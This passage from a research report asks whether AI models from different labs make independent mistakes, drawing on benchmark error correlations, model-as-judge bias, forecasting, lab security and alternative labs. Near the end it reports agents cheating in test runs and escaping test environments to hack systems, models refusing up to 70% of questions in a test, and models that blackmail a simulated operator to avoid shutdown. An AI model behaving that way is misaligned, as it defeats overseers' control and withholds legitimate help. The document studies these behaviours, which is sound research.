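Even three to four may be generous for someone who only wants to average the models. The method that gave this figure starts with a table of the correlations between all pairs of models and calculates its eigenvalues, which measure how much of the variation lies along each independent direction. The effective number is the square of their sum divided by the sum of their squares. If all n models had the same correlation r with each other, this would work out as

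n / (1 + (n − 1)r²)

The formula for averages in the first section has r where this one has r². With 24 models and a correlation of 0.5, this formula gives 3.6 effective models and the one for averages gives 1.9, so anyone who quotes an effective number has to say what it is for.

The definition of independence also causes confusion. Annan (2017) complains that climate scientists often mention it but rarely define it. Pennell and Reichler wrote that independent models reach their results in unique ways, which is independence of process, but they measured similarities between errors. Process and errors were connected in their study, because the pairs of models with the most similar remaining errors came from the same centre or shared code. But they also found similarities across all the models, which borrowing between particular centres can't easily explain. The models work at similar levels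 of detail and use similar approximations for things too small to simulate, such as individual clouds. Teams with no contact might have made many of the same choices, because their computers were equally limited.

Stopping direct copying between AI labs would probably also make the most closely related models less alike, but errors that come from a common limitation would remain. The comparison with climate models is weaker in other ways. Climate models rest largely on known physical equations, while language models learn most of what they do from text. Climate centres also have less reason to keep their methods secret. They can check their models against thermometer and satellite readings, whereas AI labs often have no agreed way to measure whether a model gave good advice.

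### Neural networks that never met

Unlike students who share textbooks or climate scientists who share code, neural networks exchange nothing during training unless a lab uses distillation, so they offer another way to test whether systems converge without copying. In 2024, Minyoung Huh, Brian Cheung, Tongzhou Wang and Phillip Isola of MIT proposed the Platonic representation hypothesis, which holds that as neural networks become more capable, their internal representations converge on a shared statistical model of reality. The name refers to Plato's cave, whose prisoners see only the shadows of real things. On this view, pictures and text are like shadows of the same reality, and a good enough network should be able to infer that reality from either.

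A representation is the list of numbers a network computes for an input such as a word or a picture. One can't compare two networks' lists directly, because the 50th number in one may have nothing to do with the 50th in the other. Huh and his co-authors instead compared which inputs each network treats as similar. They took a set of inputs, found each one's k nearest neighbours in both networks, and counted how many neighbours the networks had in common:

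alignment = average number of shared neighbours / k

If one network places "violin" nearest to "cello", "viola" and "harp", and the other places it nearest to "cello", "viola" and "bow", the score for that word is two thirds.

"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" tested 78 image models and found that those that did well on many tasks were more like each other than the weaker ones were. It also compared image models with language models, using Wikipedia pictures and their captions. The better a language model was at predicting text, the more closely its arrangement of the captions matched the image model's arrangement of the pictures, even though one had learned from text and the other from images.

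"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" gives three reasons to expect convergence. A network that has to do many tasks has fewer possible solutions than one that does a single task. Larger networks are more likely to find the best solution, if there is one. And training tends to favour simple solutions over complicated ones that fit the data equally well.

They backed this up with some mathematics for a type of training that gives things similar representations if they often occur together. Under ideal conditions, the similarity that a network learns between two things a and b is

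log [P(a and b) / (P(a) × P(b))] + a constant

If two things each appear in 1% of scenes but appear together in 0.5%, they occur together 50 times as often as they would by chance, and the logarithm of that ratio is about 3.9. If they occur together only by chance, the ratio is 1 and its logarithm is zero. If every picture corresponded to exactly one description and vice versa, things would occur together equally often in pictures and in text, so both networks would learn the same similarities.

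But a caption such as "a dog on a beach" fits thousands of different pictures, and no picture shows what somebody thinks about taxes. Huh and his co-authors acknowledged this. Citing Hooker's hardware lottery, they also acknowledged that networks might be alike because researchers share preferences and hardware. So even the people who proposed the hypothesis did not think the similarity proved that reality was the cause.

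The size of the effect is also open to interpretation. The highest score between a language model and an image model was about 0.16, with 10 neighbours for each of 1,024 picture-caption pairs, so the two models agreed on fewer than two neighbours out of ten on average. Random arrangements would agree on about 0.1 neighbours, so the similarity is real but small. With only 1,024 pictures to choose from, the nearest neighbours of a dog may be the other animals, and two models could agree on these without agreeing on finer distinctions.

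Later studies have tested the idea in other ways. In 2025, Jha and colleagues built a system that translates one language model's representations of text into another's without ever being given the same text represented by both. This would be hard unless the two models arranged their representations in much the same shape. In *Language Models Represent and Transform Concepts with Shared Geometry* (2026), Hu, Niu and Varma recorded how the representations of about 1,000 words moved when the context changed from a neutral sentence to sentences about, for example, the feelings each word evokes.

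Different words moved in different directions, but the pattern was similar across models. Hu, Niu and Varma tested this by setting aside a fifth of the words in one model and predicting how they would move, using a second model only to identify which words tend to move alike. The predictions were clearly better than chance. Among models from several families, those with higher scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, were also more similar to the most capable model, with a correlation of 0.78. The correlation between similarity and model size was only 0.31 and could have been due to chance.

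This supports the claim that more capable models are more alike, but it doesn't show why. As Hu, Niu and Varma say, the more capable models may also have had better training data. If developers got that data by filtering the web in similar ways, their models would become both better and more alike. All the models were also Transformers trained on large amounts of text, so their developers were far from isolated.

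Some of the criticism concerns the measurements. When networks have thousands of dimensions and researchers compare only a few hundred inputs, some measures of similarity come out high even for unrelated networks. Researchers can correct for this by shuffling the inputs in one network, so that "violin" in the first is paired with "gravel" in the second, and recalculating the similarity. Repeating this many times gives a null model, which shows how much similarity to expect by chance. Hu, Niu and Varma used a version of this check from a 2026 paper by Gröger and colleagues. When Gröger and colleagues applied it to the Platonic hypothesis, much of the apparent convergence in the overall shape of the representations disappeared, but networks still tended to place the same inputs near each other.

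These results support the claim that capable networks organise many things in similar ways without copying each other. That is weaker than the hypothesis, which the Trask essay mentioned earlier calls validated. Nobody has shown that these networks are approaching a single representation, or that networks with really different data and architectures would do so.

Models with similar representations can also make different mistakes. Two models that both place "violin" next to "cello" may still disagree about who wrote a particular sonata. Labs also train their models extensively after the pretraining stage that Hu, Niu and Varma studied. And alignment scores don't measure whether the shared arrangement is correct, so networks that had all learned the internet's errors could score as high as networks that had learned the truth.

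## Whether models from different labs make the same mistakes

Two networks can represent words in much the same way and still answer a question differently, so researchers compare the answers themselves to find out whether models fail together. Multiple-choice tests are the easiest place to start. Language models often choose the same wrong options, and researchers mostly disagree about why. When two students keep making the same mistakes on a test, one may have copied from the other, both may have revised from the same faulty notes, or the wrong options may be ones that would tempt almost anyone.

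### The same wrong answers

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often each pair of models chose the same option on questions both got wrong. It used answers that two public leaderboards had already collected. Stanford's HELM had tested 71 models from 15 companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, on 14,042 four-option MMLU questions. The paper also used 349 models' answers to 12,032 harder questions, mostly with ten options, from the leaderboard run by Hugging Face, a website where developers share open-weight models.

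| Leaderboard | Same wrong answer | Rate if wrong answers were random | Pairs above the random rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| **HELM** (71 models) | 60% | 33% | 97.5% |
| **Hugging Face** (349 models) | 42% | 13% | 100% |

Unrelated models can share errors more often than random guessing would predict, though, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others. Suppose three quarters of the wrong answers to a four-option question go to one option and the rest split evenly between the other two. Two unrelated models that both got the question wrong would then agree 0.75² + 0.125² + 0.125² of the time, or about 59%, which is almost exactly the HELM average. A mistake in the answer key would also raise the measured agreement, because two models that both gave the correct answer would count as sharing an error.

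Some pairs of models choose the same wrong answer far too often for tempting options to be the reason. When Google's text-unicorn and Writer's Palmyra X v3 were both wrong, they chose the same option 99.87% of the time. They were both wrong on the same 22% or so of all questions, and Palmyra got only about 22% wrong in total, so text-unicorn must have missed nearly every question that Palmyra missed. Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between the two. A shared base model or a mix-up in the leaderboard's records could explain the match.

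### Shared components and shared ability

The component-sharing hypothesis is that systems built from the same parts, such as a base model or a set of training data, fail on the same cases. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold, 2026) credits a 2022 paper by Rishi Bommasani and colleagues with early evidence for it. If the hypothesis is right, a customer who wants an independent second opinion should buy it from a different company.

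Kim and colleagues tested this with a regression, which estimates how much each characteristic of a pair of models adds to its agreement on errors. For HELM, the result was

agreement = 0.602 + 0.022 × same company + 0.055 × accuracy₁ + 0.054 × accuracy₂ + 0.026 × accuracy₁ × accuracy₂

"Same company" is 1 if one company made both models and 0 otherwise. The accuracies are in standard deviations above or below the average model. On HELM, two average models from different companies should therefore agree on 60.2% of the questions they both get wrong, and two from the same company on 62.4%. If both models are one standard deviation more accurate than average, the figure rises to 73.7%, even when they come from different companies. That increase of 13.5 percentage points is about six times the 2.2-point increase from having the same maker.

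Shared components mattered more on Hugging Face. Having the same company added 6.6 percentage points and having the same architecture added 7.6, while raising both models' accuracy by one standard deviation added about 5. Many models there are modified versions of the same few open-weight models, so two with the same architecture often also started from the same weights.

HELM is closer to the frontier labs' situation, and the small effect of company there suggests that a customer who wants a second opinion gains little by choosing a model from another company. This doesn't refute the component-sharing hypothesis, because the regression leaves out shared training data, which may be the component that matters most. If every company trains on the same web pages, the regression can't estimate their effect, because it has no pair of models without them to compare. Any effect they have is already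 included in the 60.2%.

Cohen and colleagues worked out mathematically when shared data should make models fail together. They distinguish failures caused by the data from failures caused by chance in training. Suppose a lender's dataset contains 1,000 people chosen at random, and one in 1,000 people in the population belongs to a certain group of reliable borrowers. The chance that the dataset includes nobody from the group is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%. If that happens, every model trained on the dataset may turn the group down, and training five models instead of one won't help.

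If five lenders each collect data on their own 1,000 people, the chance that all of them miss the group falls to 0.7%. The chance would also be 0.7% if they pooled their data and each trained on all 5,000 people, so the improvement in this example comes entirely from having more data.

Models are less likely to share mistakes that come from chance in training. If a model gets a certain case wrong in 30% of training runs, depending on its random starting values, five separate runs on the same data will all get it wrong only 0.24% of the time. Having several labs would then be useful even if they all had the same data, because at least one model would almost always get the case right.

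The theory covers yes-or-no decisions under ideal conditions, so these percentages don't apply to chatbots. But labs collect text from the same internet, so if a mistake comes from what people have or haven't written there, having more labs train on it won't remove the mistake.

### Models as judges of other models

The more accurate two models are, the more often they agree simply because both are right. Two independent models that are each right 90% of the time will both be right on 81% of questions. Kim and colleagues avoided this problem by looking only at errors. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, instead used all the answers and subtracted the agreement that accuracy alone would produce. Their measure, called CAPA, is

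(observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Suppose two models each answer 80% of four-option questions correctly. If they were independent, both would be right on 64% of questions and both wrong on 4%. If their wrong answers were random, they would give the same one in a third of the cases where both are wrong, so their expected agreement is about 65.3%. If they actually agree on 80% of questions, CAPA is (0.80 − 0.653)/(1 − 0.653), or about 0.42. A value of 0 means that they agree only as much as independent models would, and 1 means that they always agree.

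CAPA can also use the probabilities a model gives to each option. A model that gives A 51% and B 49% then scores as very similar to one with the percentages reversed, although their top answers differ.

Goel and colleagues also found that more capable models make more similar mistakes. That could be a problem for labs, which increasingly use models to grade other models. In one experiment, nine models graded 39 models' free-text answers to 8,707 questions, without an answer key. Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B's answers as correct, but only 67% of those from Meta's Llama-3.1-70B. The Llama model scored higher on a multiple-choice version of the same questions, with 51% to the small Qwen model's 41%.

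Goel and colleagues found that all nine judges gave higher marks to models more like themselves, even after accounting for the models' accuracy. According to Kim and colleagues, this happens because a judge marks a wrong answer as correct if it would give the same answer, so a model that shares the judge's mistakes gets credit for them. The judge also marks down a better model for correct answers that the judge itself would get wrong. The hospital in the first section uses one lab's model to check another's, so the checker will let through the mistakes that both models make.

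Differences between models can also help in training. When a weaker model labelled examples for a stronger one to learn from, the stronger model improved more if the two were less alike.

These results come from fairly old models. The newest in the HELM data date from late 2024, and none is a reasoning model. Goel and colleagues' judges were models from the same period, such as Llama 3.3 and Qwen2.5. Labs have since put much more effort into reinforcement learning, where Sutskever thinks their models start to differ, so the trend towards more similar mistakes may not have continued.

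### Whether hard questions explain it

Neither study fully allows for the fact that some questions are harder than others, as Kim and colleagues acknowledge. A year later, one of them, Nikhil Garg, helped to write the most serious challenge to their result. Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, reanalysed the same leaderboards with a null model that includes difficulty. They took it from item response theory, a method for analysing exams. The chance that model j gets item i right is

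Φ(aᵢ × θⱼ + dᵢ)

where θ is the model's ability, d is how easy the item is, and a is how strongly the item separates good models from bad ones. The function Φ, the cumulative normal distribution, turns the result into a probability. If a is 1, a model with an ability of 0.5 has a 93% chance on an easy item with d = 1 and a 16% chance on a hard one with d = −1.5. The null model assumes that, once these numbers are fixed, one model's success has no bearing on another's.

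For their main analysis, Jo and colleagues treated each answer option as a separate item. A model is marked correct on a wrong option if it does not choose it. This lets the null model account for some wrong options being chosen more often than others.

They then took the difference between each result and the null model's prediction. Excess agreement is the correlation between two models' differences across all items, so it is high mainly when both models fail on items they were expected to get right. If both fail on the hard item above, each falls short of its prediction by 0.16, and the product of the two shortfalls is 0.03. If both fail on the easy item, each falls short by 0.93, and the product is 0.87.

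This removed most of the excess agreement on HELM. Some pairs went from agreeing much more than independent models would to agreeing slightly less. On Hugging Face, the excess shrank but didn't disappear.

Jo and colleagues' second experiment shows why it would be premature to conclude that HELM's models are independent and just find the same questions hard. The null model infers how hard a question is from how many models fail it, so the result depends on which models are tested.

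When Jo and colleagues analysed only OpenAI's models, they found almost no excess agreement, although these models probably share a lot of data and design. As they added models from other companies, OpenAI's models began to look correlated. The same thing happened with 40 simple models that predicted from census data whether a person earned more than $50,000. All 40 were random forests, which combine many decision trees, and they looked independent until Jo and colleagues added other types of model.

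If ten models from one company all answer that Sydney is the capital of Australia, and no other models take the test, the question looks extremely hard, and its difficulty seems enough to explain their failure. If twenty other models also take the test and answer "Canberra", the question is clearly easy, and the ten share a strange mistake. Similarly, if the models of all the frontier labs made the same mistake, comparing them with one another would make the question look hard rather than reveal the shared mistake.

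Even with a more flexible null model, researchers have to decide what counts as ordinary agreement. Jo and colleagues also gave each AI model many separate abilities instead of one, up to 64, and the excess agreement fell towards zero. They proved that a sufficiently flexible null model can make any pattern of answers look independent. If every lab's model is weak in maritime law because the internet contains little of it, researchers might disagree about whether to call that a hard subject or monoculture.

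They are fairly confident that some of the agreement among the Hugging Face models comes from a common origin, as the component-sharing hypothesis predicts. In a null model with two abilities, these models fell into two groups, which seemed to reflect developer and model family rather than the subjects the models were good at. They couldn't reach a conclusion for HELM, because its models differed almost only in overall accuracy. That could mean the models are independent, or that they are too similar for the method to work. HELM is the dataset with the leading labs' models, so the question remains open for the models that matter most to this report.

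The hospital can ignore much of this dispute when it measures its risk, because it needs to know how often the second model misses what the first one missed. A shared mistake is equally dangerous whether the question was hard or both models were trained on the same bad web page. Eckhardt and Lee showed for software that hard cases are enough to make separate systems fail together. The cause matters when the hospital tries to reduce the risk. A model trained on different data might catch a shared misconception, but it may do no better on a hard question.

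Kim and colleagues simulated how shared model errors could affect hiring. Twenty employers ranked the same applicants for the same kind of job, and each interviewed its top quarter. If the employers had ranked applicants at random, all twenty would have rejected about 0.3% of them (0.75²⁰). When each employer used a randomly chosen language model, about 20% of applicants got no interviews. Some of them were presumably unsuitable, so not all of these rejections were mistakes.

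In a related simulation where each employer had one vacancy, employers did best at hiring well-qualified people when they used the latest model from each company. Those models agreed more than randomly chosen ones, but their greater accuracy outweighed the loss of independence.

### Forecasts

Models can also be compared on forecasts, where the errors are numbers and people may want to average the models' answers. For *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro for probabilities on 568 yes-or-no questions from the forecasting website Metaculus. Each error was the forecast minus the outcome, with yes counting as 1 and no as 0. The correlation between the models' errors averaged 0.77 across the three pairs. It was 0.82 for GPT and Claude, 0.75 for GPT and Gemini, and 0.74 for Claude and Gemini.

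All the questions were already settled, so the models may have seen some of the answers in training. Spiro removed 154 questions on which all three models were very confident and correct, and the average correlation hardly changed.

The formula from the first section gives 3 / (1 + 2 × 0.77), so the three models were equivalent to about 1.2 independent ones. Spiro's own figure is 1.3. Averaging the three forecasts would reduce the variance of the error by about 15%, compared with 67% if the errors were independent.

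A large part of the correlation may come from how Spiro defines an error, so it doesn't prove that the three models think almost identically. Each model's error is calculated from the same outcome. Two perfect forecasters would both give a fair coin a 50% chance of landing heads, so their errors would be identical on every toss, even though neither had copied the other or made a mistake.

Even forecasters who know nothing can have highly correlated errors. Suppose two people invent their forecasts separately, with an average of 50% and a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, and half of the questions turn out to be yes. The outcome has a variance of 0.25 and each person's guesses have a variance of 0.04, so the correlation between their errors is

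0.25 / (0.25 + 0.04) ≈ 0.86

That is higher than the 0.77 for the three models. Spiro points out that human forecasters' errors usually have correlations of 0.1 to 0.3, but comparing those figures with the models' is fair only if they were calculated in the same way on similar questions. The résumé scores in Kim and colleagues' study have a related weakness. The study measured each model's error against a human rating, so any oddity in that rating counted as an error for every model.

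The figure of 1.2 still measures how little averaging the three models would have helped on these questions, but it doesn't measure how much of their shared error the models could have avoided. The Metaculus users' combined forecast suggests they could have avoided much of it, since its average squared error was 0.084, compared with 0.161 for the best of the three models. But the users could follow the news, while the models got only the question and some background.

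All three models overestimated the chance of yes, by 7 to 14 percentage points on average, which is better evidence of a common fault. Averaging their forecasts would leave most of this bias in place. Metaculus users may once have had a similar bias. On technology questions settled before ChatGPT came out, they overestimated yes by about 25 points, as much as the models did. Across five subjects, the users' biases correlated with the models' at 0.87. This would make sense if the models had learned their biases from human writing, but five subjects are very few, and the correlation was slightly negative on questions settled later.

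### Open-ended answers

Much of what people ask a chatbot has no correct answer. *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) tested 25 models on 100 open-ended requests, collecting 50 answers to each request from each model. It used embedding similarity to measure how close the answers were in meaning. The average similarity between two models' answers ranged from 0.71 to 0.82, depending on the pair. DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o scored 0.81, and when asked to advertise a phone case, both used the phrase "Elevate your iPhone with our".

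These figures are higher than the 0.1 to 0.2 that Jiang and colleagues give for randomly paired answers, but they warn that the random pairs only give a sense of the scale and aren't a matched baseline. Random pairs mostly answer different requests, and two answers about phone cases will always be closer to each other than to an answer about oxygen.

For a fairer comparison, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, took pairs of answers that met the same request with different ideas, such as one comparing time to a river and another comparing it to a thief. Half of these pairs had a similarity above about 0.7. The low end of the range between models, 0.71, is therefore roughly what we would expect from models with different ideas, while the high end, 0.82, is clearly above it.

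Schaeffer and colleagues also found that 20–32% of the different-idea pairs scored above 0.8, the level Jiang and colleagues had treated as a sign of strong repetition. In the original study, 61% of pairs scored above it, even with a setting meant to make answers more varied. That is higher than the rate for different-idea pairs, but it comes from comparing answers from the same model, so it is better evidence that each model repeats itself than that different labs' models agree.

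Another of Jiang and colleagues' measures does compare models directly. For each request, they took the 50 most similar answers out of 1,250 and counted how many models had written them. The average was about eight. All 50 could come from one model if each model's answers were distinctive. Schaeffer and colleagues calculate that they would come from about 22 models if the answers didn't depend on which model wrote them. The models' answers therefore overlap considerably, though one can still partly tell the models apart.

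In the most current of these comparisons, Schaeffer and colleagues tested 15 newer models from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI. When asked for a metaphor about time, the models mentioned a river in 604 of 750 answers (81%), compared with 90% for the older open-weight models in the original study. The newer models still gave very similar answers, but this was one of the least varied of the twelve topics tested.

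People have compared time to a river since Heraclitus, so human writers might often make the comparison too. Neither study includes human answers to the same requests. Schaeffer and colleagues ran a small trial to collect some, but dropped it because they suspected most participants had used AI.

Some of the sameness is a default that prompting can change. When Schaeffer and colleagues told the models to write as a poet known for startling images, the most common idea on each topic fell from 48% to about 35% of the answers that could be classified. But the number of different ideas didn't clearly increase.

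Jiang and colleagues suggest that companies may use overlapping data or train on text from other models, as in distillation, but they didn't test either explanation. Shared clichés also don't show that models make the same mistakes, since two models that both compare time to a river may still disagree about a diagnosis.

### Conduct

Models can also differ in how they behave when carrying out a task. On the lasting-difference view, they should diverge most in conduct and judgement, because these depend heavily on later training. None of the studies above tests this, since they all compare models' answers rather than their actions as agents.

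Two models that misbehave at very different rates can't overlap much in their misbehavior. If one agent cheats in 1% of runs and another in 60%, both cheat in at most 1% of runs, even if the first cheats only in situations where the second also does. When the second cheats, it therefore nearly always cheats alone. But the best models have similar scores on multiple-choice tests, so they can easily fail on the same questions.

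Similar rates would be harder to interpret, because two agents that both cheat in 4% of runs could do so in the same situations or in quite different ones. Serious incidents have occurred at more than one lab. According to Reuters, both OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed in 2026 that AI agents had got out of test environments and hacked other systems.

A lab that wants to use a rival's model to monitor its own agents would also need to know how well that model detects cheating. A cheating rate measures how often a model cheats when it has the chance, and a model that rarely cheats could still be bad at noticing when another one does. To test this, someone would have to show each model records of the others' runs and count how much of the cheating it missed.

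## What it would take to keep a lab separate

To develop its methods independently, a lab would have to control which of its ideas get out and which of its rivals' ideas get in. Security experts have thought a lot about how to stop ideas getting out, because that also protects them from theft. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), written for the research organisation RAND, explains how a lab could protect its methods from attackers ranging from lone amateurs to foreign intelligence services.

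Algorithmic insights, the techniques and design knowledge that make models better or cheaper to train, are harder to protect than model weights, which are enormous files that a lab can keep on a few guarded servers. An insight may be in the code, a slide deck, a chat channel and the memory of everyone who has worked on it. Some of the most valuable insights can also be explained very briefly. Participants in RAND's 2025 workshop thought that an idea like the Transformer's attention mechanism could leak through an overheard phone call or a conversation at a party.

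### How ideas leak

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list 44 ways to get hold of an insight. Of these, 38 come from an earlier RAND report on protecting model weights and range from stolen passwords to seduction and armed break-ins. Most of the six new ones matter because people can see or hear an insight. A spy might photograph a whiteboard through a window, hide a microphone in a meeting room, look over a researcher's shoulder, or start a friendly technical conversation at a conference. The fifth route is through former employees, and the sixth is to poison a model's training data so that the model later reveals secrets.

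The experts RAND consulted worried most about people. They also thought that even an amateur could exploit some weaknesses, such as badly configured systems, because these result from the lab's own mistakes.

RAND's main remedy is compartmentalisation, dividing up secrets so that few people know any one of them and hardly anyone knows them all. Suppose each person who knows a training recipe has a 1% chance of revealing it in a given year, independently of the others. The chance that it gets revealed that year is about 95% if 300 people know it (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰), but only 18% if 20 people do.

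RAND describes five levels of security. Each includes the measures of the levels below it.

| Level | Attacker it should stop | Attacker's budget | How the lab divides its secrets |
|---|---|---|---|
| **1** | An amateur working for several days | $1,000 | It doesn't |
| **2** | A professional hacker working for several weeks | $10,000 | Managers share secrets only with people who need them |
| **3** | Ten professionals working for months, or a disloyal employee | $1 million | Software enforces formal compartments |
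| **4** | A hundred specialists working for a year | $10 million | Each compartment has its own encryption keys |
| **5** | A thousand leading experts working for years | $1 billion | Compartments have separate staff and buildings |

### A researcher's week

To illustrate the levels, RAND imagines a Dr. Chen, who helps choose training data at a company called FrontierOrg. Another team has a secret recipe that makes training much cheaper, and Chen needs to know how well it works with different data. With no precautions, a colleague pastes the whole recipe into a chat channel that dozens of people can read. RAND follows only this request, but its lists of security measures suggest what the rest of Chen's week would be like.

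At level 2, Chen's week is much like one at any careful software company. She can't open the recipe team's files, so on Monday she asks her manager, who asks the other team's leader, who sends a summary of how the results vary with the data. On Tuesday she works at home on an encrypted laptop with approved browser extensions. On Thursday she goes to a conference, where her security training may help her notice that a stranger's questions are oddly specific.

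At level 3, the recipe team is codenamed ALPINE and Chen's team is codenamed SUMMIT. Chen has signed a confidentiality agreement specific to SUMMIT. An ALPINE researcher writes her a summary that leaves out the techniques, and the monitoring software raises an alert because ALPINE has never sent anything to SUMMIT before. Chen can't use her own laptop or a USB stick for research, and she has to lock away her notes when she leaves her desk. If she opens far more files than usual on Friday, the security team may investigate. She can still work from home and meet outside researchers, but she knows much less about how her company trains its models.

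At level 5, Chen doesn't know who works in ALPINE. She sends her request through administrators who have no access to the technical content. Two ALPINE researchers write the summary, a security officer reviews it, and staff hand it over on a storage device at a set place, with two people present. Chen leaves her phone outside the secure area each morning and is searched on her way out. She may have to live on or near the site, and she can't discuss the secrets over dinner. She may not be able to attend the conference. Some of her foreign colleagues have probably had to leave the project, because RAND recommends limiting access to people with security clearance from a single country.

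Brass-Gershovich and colleagues think labs could start on level 3 now, since defence contractors already work under similar rules. Levels 4 and 5 could take years to prepare and might need government help. The experts mostly agreed that strong security was necessary against powerful states and very costly, but disagreed about when it was worth the cost.

### Theft and ordinary influence

RAND is concerned with people who take ideas without permission, but most of the influence between labs is legal. Labs publish papers, sell access to their models, work with cloud companies' engineers and lose staff to competitors.

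Compartments would reduce some of this influence. A researcher who leaves a level-3 lab knows about fewer of its failed experiments, so they can warn their next employer about fewer dead ends. That is particularly useful in California, where a lab can't use a non-compete to delay the move. Compartments also limit what employees can reveal through gossip. Labs already have some compartments, but Shlegeris thinks a technical employee still learns more than half of what the chief executive knows and a well-connected outsider doesn't.

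Security protects an idea much less when customers can see it. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give reasoning models as an example of an idea that outsiders can easily notice and reverse-engineer. Once o1 was on sale, even level 5 security would have protected the idea no better than a publication embargo.

Preventing leaks also doesn't stop a lab from adopting its rivals' ideas. A level-5 lab could still read DeepSeek's papers, inspect Kimi's weights, buy Nvidia's chips and compete on the usual benchmarks. A few security measures would incidentally limit some outside influence. At level 4, for instance, developers who handle sensitive insights can't use coding assistants that run on another company's servers.

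To shut out other labs' ideas, a lab would need something more like clean-room design. In the early 1980s, Phoenix Technologies wanted to make software compatible with IBM's personal computer without copying IBM's code. One group studied the code and described what it did. A second group, who had never seen the code, wrote a new program from the description. A lab could similarly forbid one of its teams from reading rivals' papers. But it would have more trouble staffing that team than Phoenix, which only needed programmers who hadn't read one particular program, because very few people can train large models without having learned how everyone else does it.

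### Labs founded on a different approach

Founding a lab on a different approach is more realistic, as David Silver did with Ineffable Intelligence in London. Fortune (2026) describes Silver as one of reinforcement learning's most dogmatic proponents, who argued that nothing else could produce AI that surpasses human knowledge. Other labs first pretrain a model on human writing, but Ineffable plans to skip that step. *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence*, by its Sequoia investors Huang and Lin, summarises the plan as "No pre-training. No imitation." The system is supposed to learn from the consequences of its own actions.

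Silver has done this before on a smaller scale. His AlphaZero taught itself chess, shogi and Go from the rules alone (Stanciuc, 2026, *AlphaGo’s David Silver puts his superintelligence bet on Google Cloud*). But the rules of chess also determine who has won, and no such rules exist for judging a legal memo.

Sutskever thinks pretrained models are alike mainly because they share training data. If the plan works, Ineffable will avoid this by training its system without internet text, so the system won't learn the mistakes in that text. Ineffable should also have less need for the suppliers who sell other labs tasks written by human experts.

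Ineffable still has ties to other labs through its staff and hardware. Kahn (2026), in *Ineffable Intelligence adds six ‘cofounders,’ hiring veterans from Google DeepMind*, reports that four of the six new cofounders were Silver's colleagues at DeepMind, and three of those had worked with him on the same StarCraft-playing system. Ineffable also runs on Nvidia's Vera Rubin chips in Google's cloud. Sutskever's company, which is pursuing a different approach, has access to the same Nvidia platform, according to SiliconANGLE's *Ilya Sutskever’s Safe Superintelligence gets access to Nvidia's Vera Rubin platform* (2026).

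We probably won't know for some time how different the results are. FutureSearch, a forecasting company, found no paper, demo or benchmark result from Ineffable. Its median forecast for the first public technical result is November 2027, with a one-in-ten chance that it comes after late 2029. Even then, the system may not be much use for checking other labs' models. AlphaZero, for example, hasn't absorbed false claims about medicine, but it can't read, so it couldn't check another model's medical answers. If Ineffable has to teach its system human language, it may end up using some of the text it wanted to avoid.

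Yann LeCun left Meta at the end of 2025 and founded Advanced Machine Intelligence, based in Paris. He doubts that predicting text one token at a time will produce a system that understands the physical world. In his alternative, a model is given a video with parts hidden and predicts a compressed description of the missing parts. It doesn't have to predict every pixel, so it can ignore details such as how each leaf on a tree moves.

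LeCun and colleagues at Meta had already tested this in *V-JEPA 2* (Assran, Bardes and colleagues, 2025). They trained a model on more than a million hours of internet video and then on less than 62 hours of robot video. The model could then control robot arms to pick up and put down objects in two labs that had supplied no training data. The training goal was unusual, but the network was a Transformer and most of the video came from the internet. Meta also released the work publicly, so any rival could use it. If LeCun's approach succeeds, other labs may move towards it, and the company could stop being distinctive even if its own methods stayed the same.

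Researchers from MIT founded Liquid AI in 2023. They were known for liquid neural networks, a design inspired by a worm's nervous system. For LFM2, a family of small language models it released in 2025, the company searched for designs that ran quickly on phones and laptops. It settled on ten convolution layers, which combine information from nearby tokens, and six layers of grouped-query attention. It then pretrained the models on 10 trillion tokens, mostly English text, and reported scores on familiar tests such as MMLU.

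LFM2 suggests that a lab can start from an unusual idea, keep an unusual architecture and still end up with much the same data and tests as everyone else once it wants to sell a language model. The evidence is weak, since LFM2 is far from the frontier and is the work of only one company. Ineffable may avoid this convergence for as long as its investors will wait for a product.

### Who would pay for independence

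A lab that ignored other labs' ideas would have to spend much more on computing power than its rivals. According to Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, better algorithms halved the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. That is three halvings in two years, which reduces the requirement to an eighth. Suppose one lab accounts for a fifth of this progress and stops using everyone else's ideas. It would get only 0.6 halvings in two years and still need about 66% of the original computing power, roughly five times as much as its rivals. This estimate is probably too pessimistic, since the lab would rediscover some of the missing ideas, but few investors would accept even half that disadvantage.

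A lab that adopts level 5 to protect its ideas could also drive away the researchers who have them. Tom Hurd, the founder of Zeki Data, told Nolan that DeepMind's losses of researchers coincided with its stricter rules on publishing. Hurd also noticed that many researchers were leaving to start companies and "bringing some of their friends with them". The timing doesn't prove that the rules caused the departures.

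The incentives are a deeper problem. In the earlier example of five teams, independence made it much more likely that at least one would succeed, but it didn't change any single team's chance. Society benefits from the variety, but a lab that gives up useful contact to provide it is only worse off.

This is an argument for public funding. The British state fund Sovereign AI (2026) has invested in Ineffable and describes the lab's aim as building systems that learn "beyond the limits of human-generated data". A government could also pay directly for different methods. Research on N-version programming suggests this would do more than isolation alone.

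### Shared safety work

Isolation would also make it harder for labs to learn from each other about safety. In summer 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran their own safety tests on each other's public models. Anthropic found that OpenAI's o3 behaved as well as or better than its own models, but that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were too willing to help simulated users do harm. OpenAI found that Claude models refused to answer up to 70% of the questions in a test of how often models invent facts, while its own reasoning models refused less often but invented more facts. In Anthropic's tests, models from both companies sometimes tried to blackmail a simulated operator to avoid being shut down.

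The exchange was useful partly because the companies had developed different tests. A company tends to test for problems it has already thought of, so a rival's tests may reveal others.

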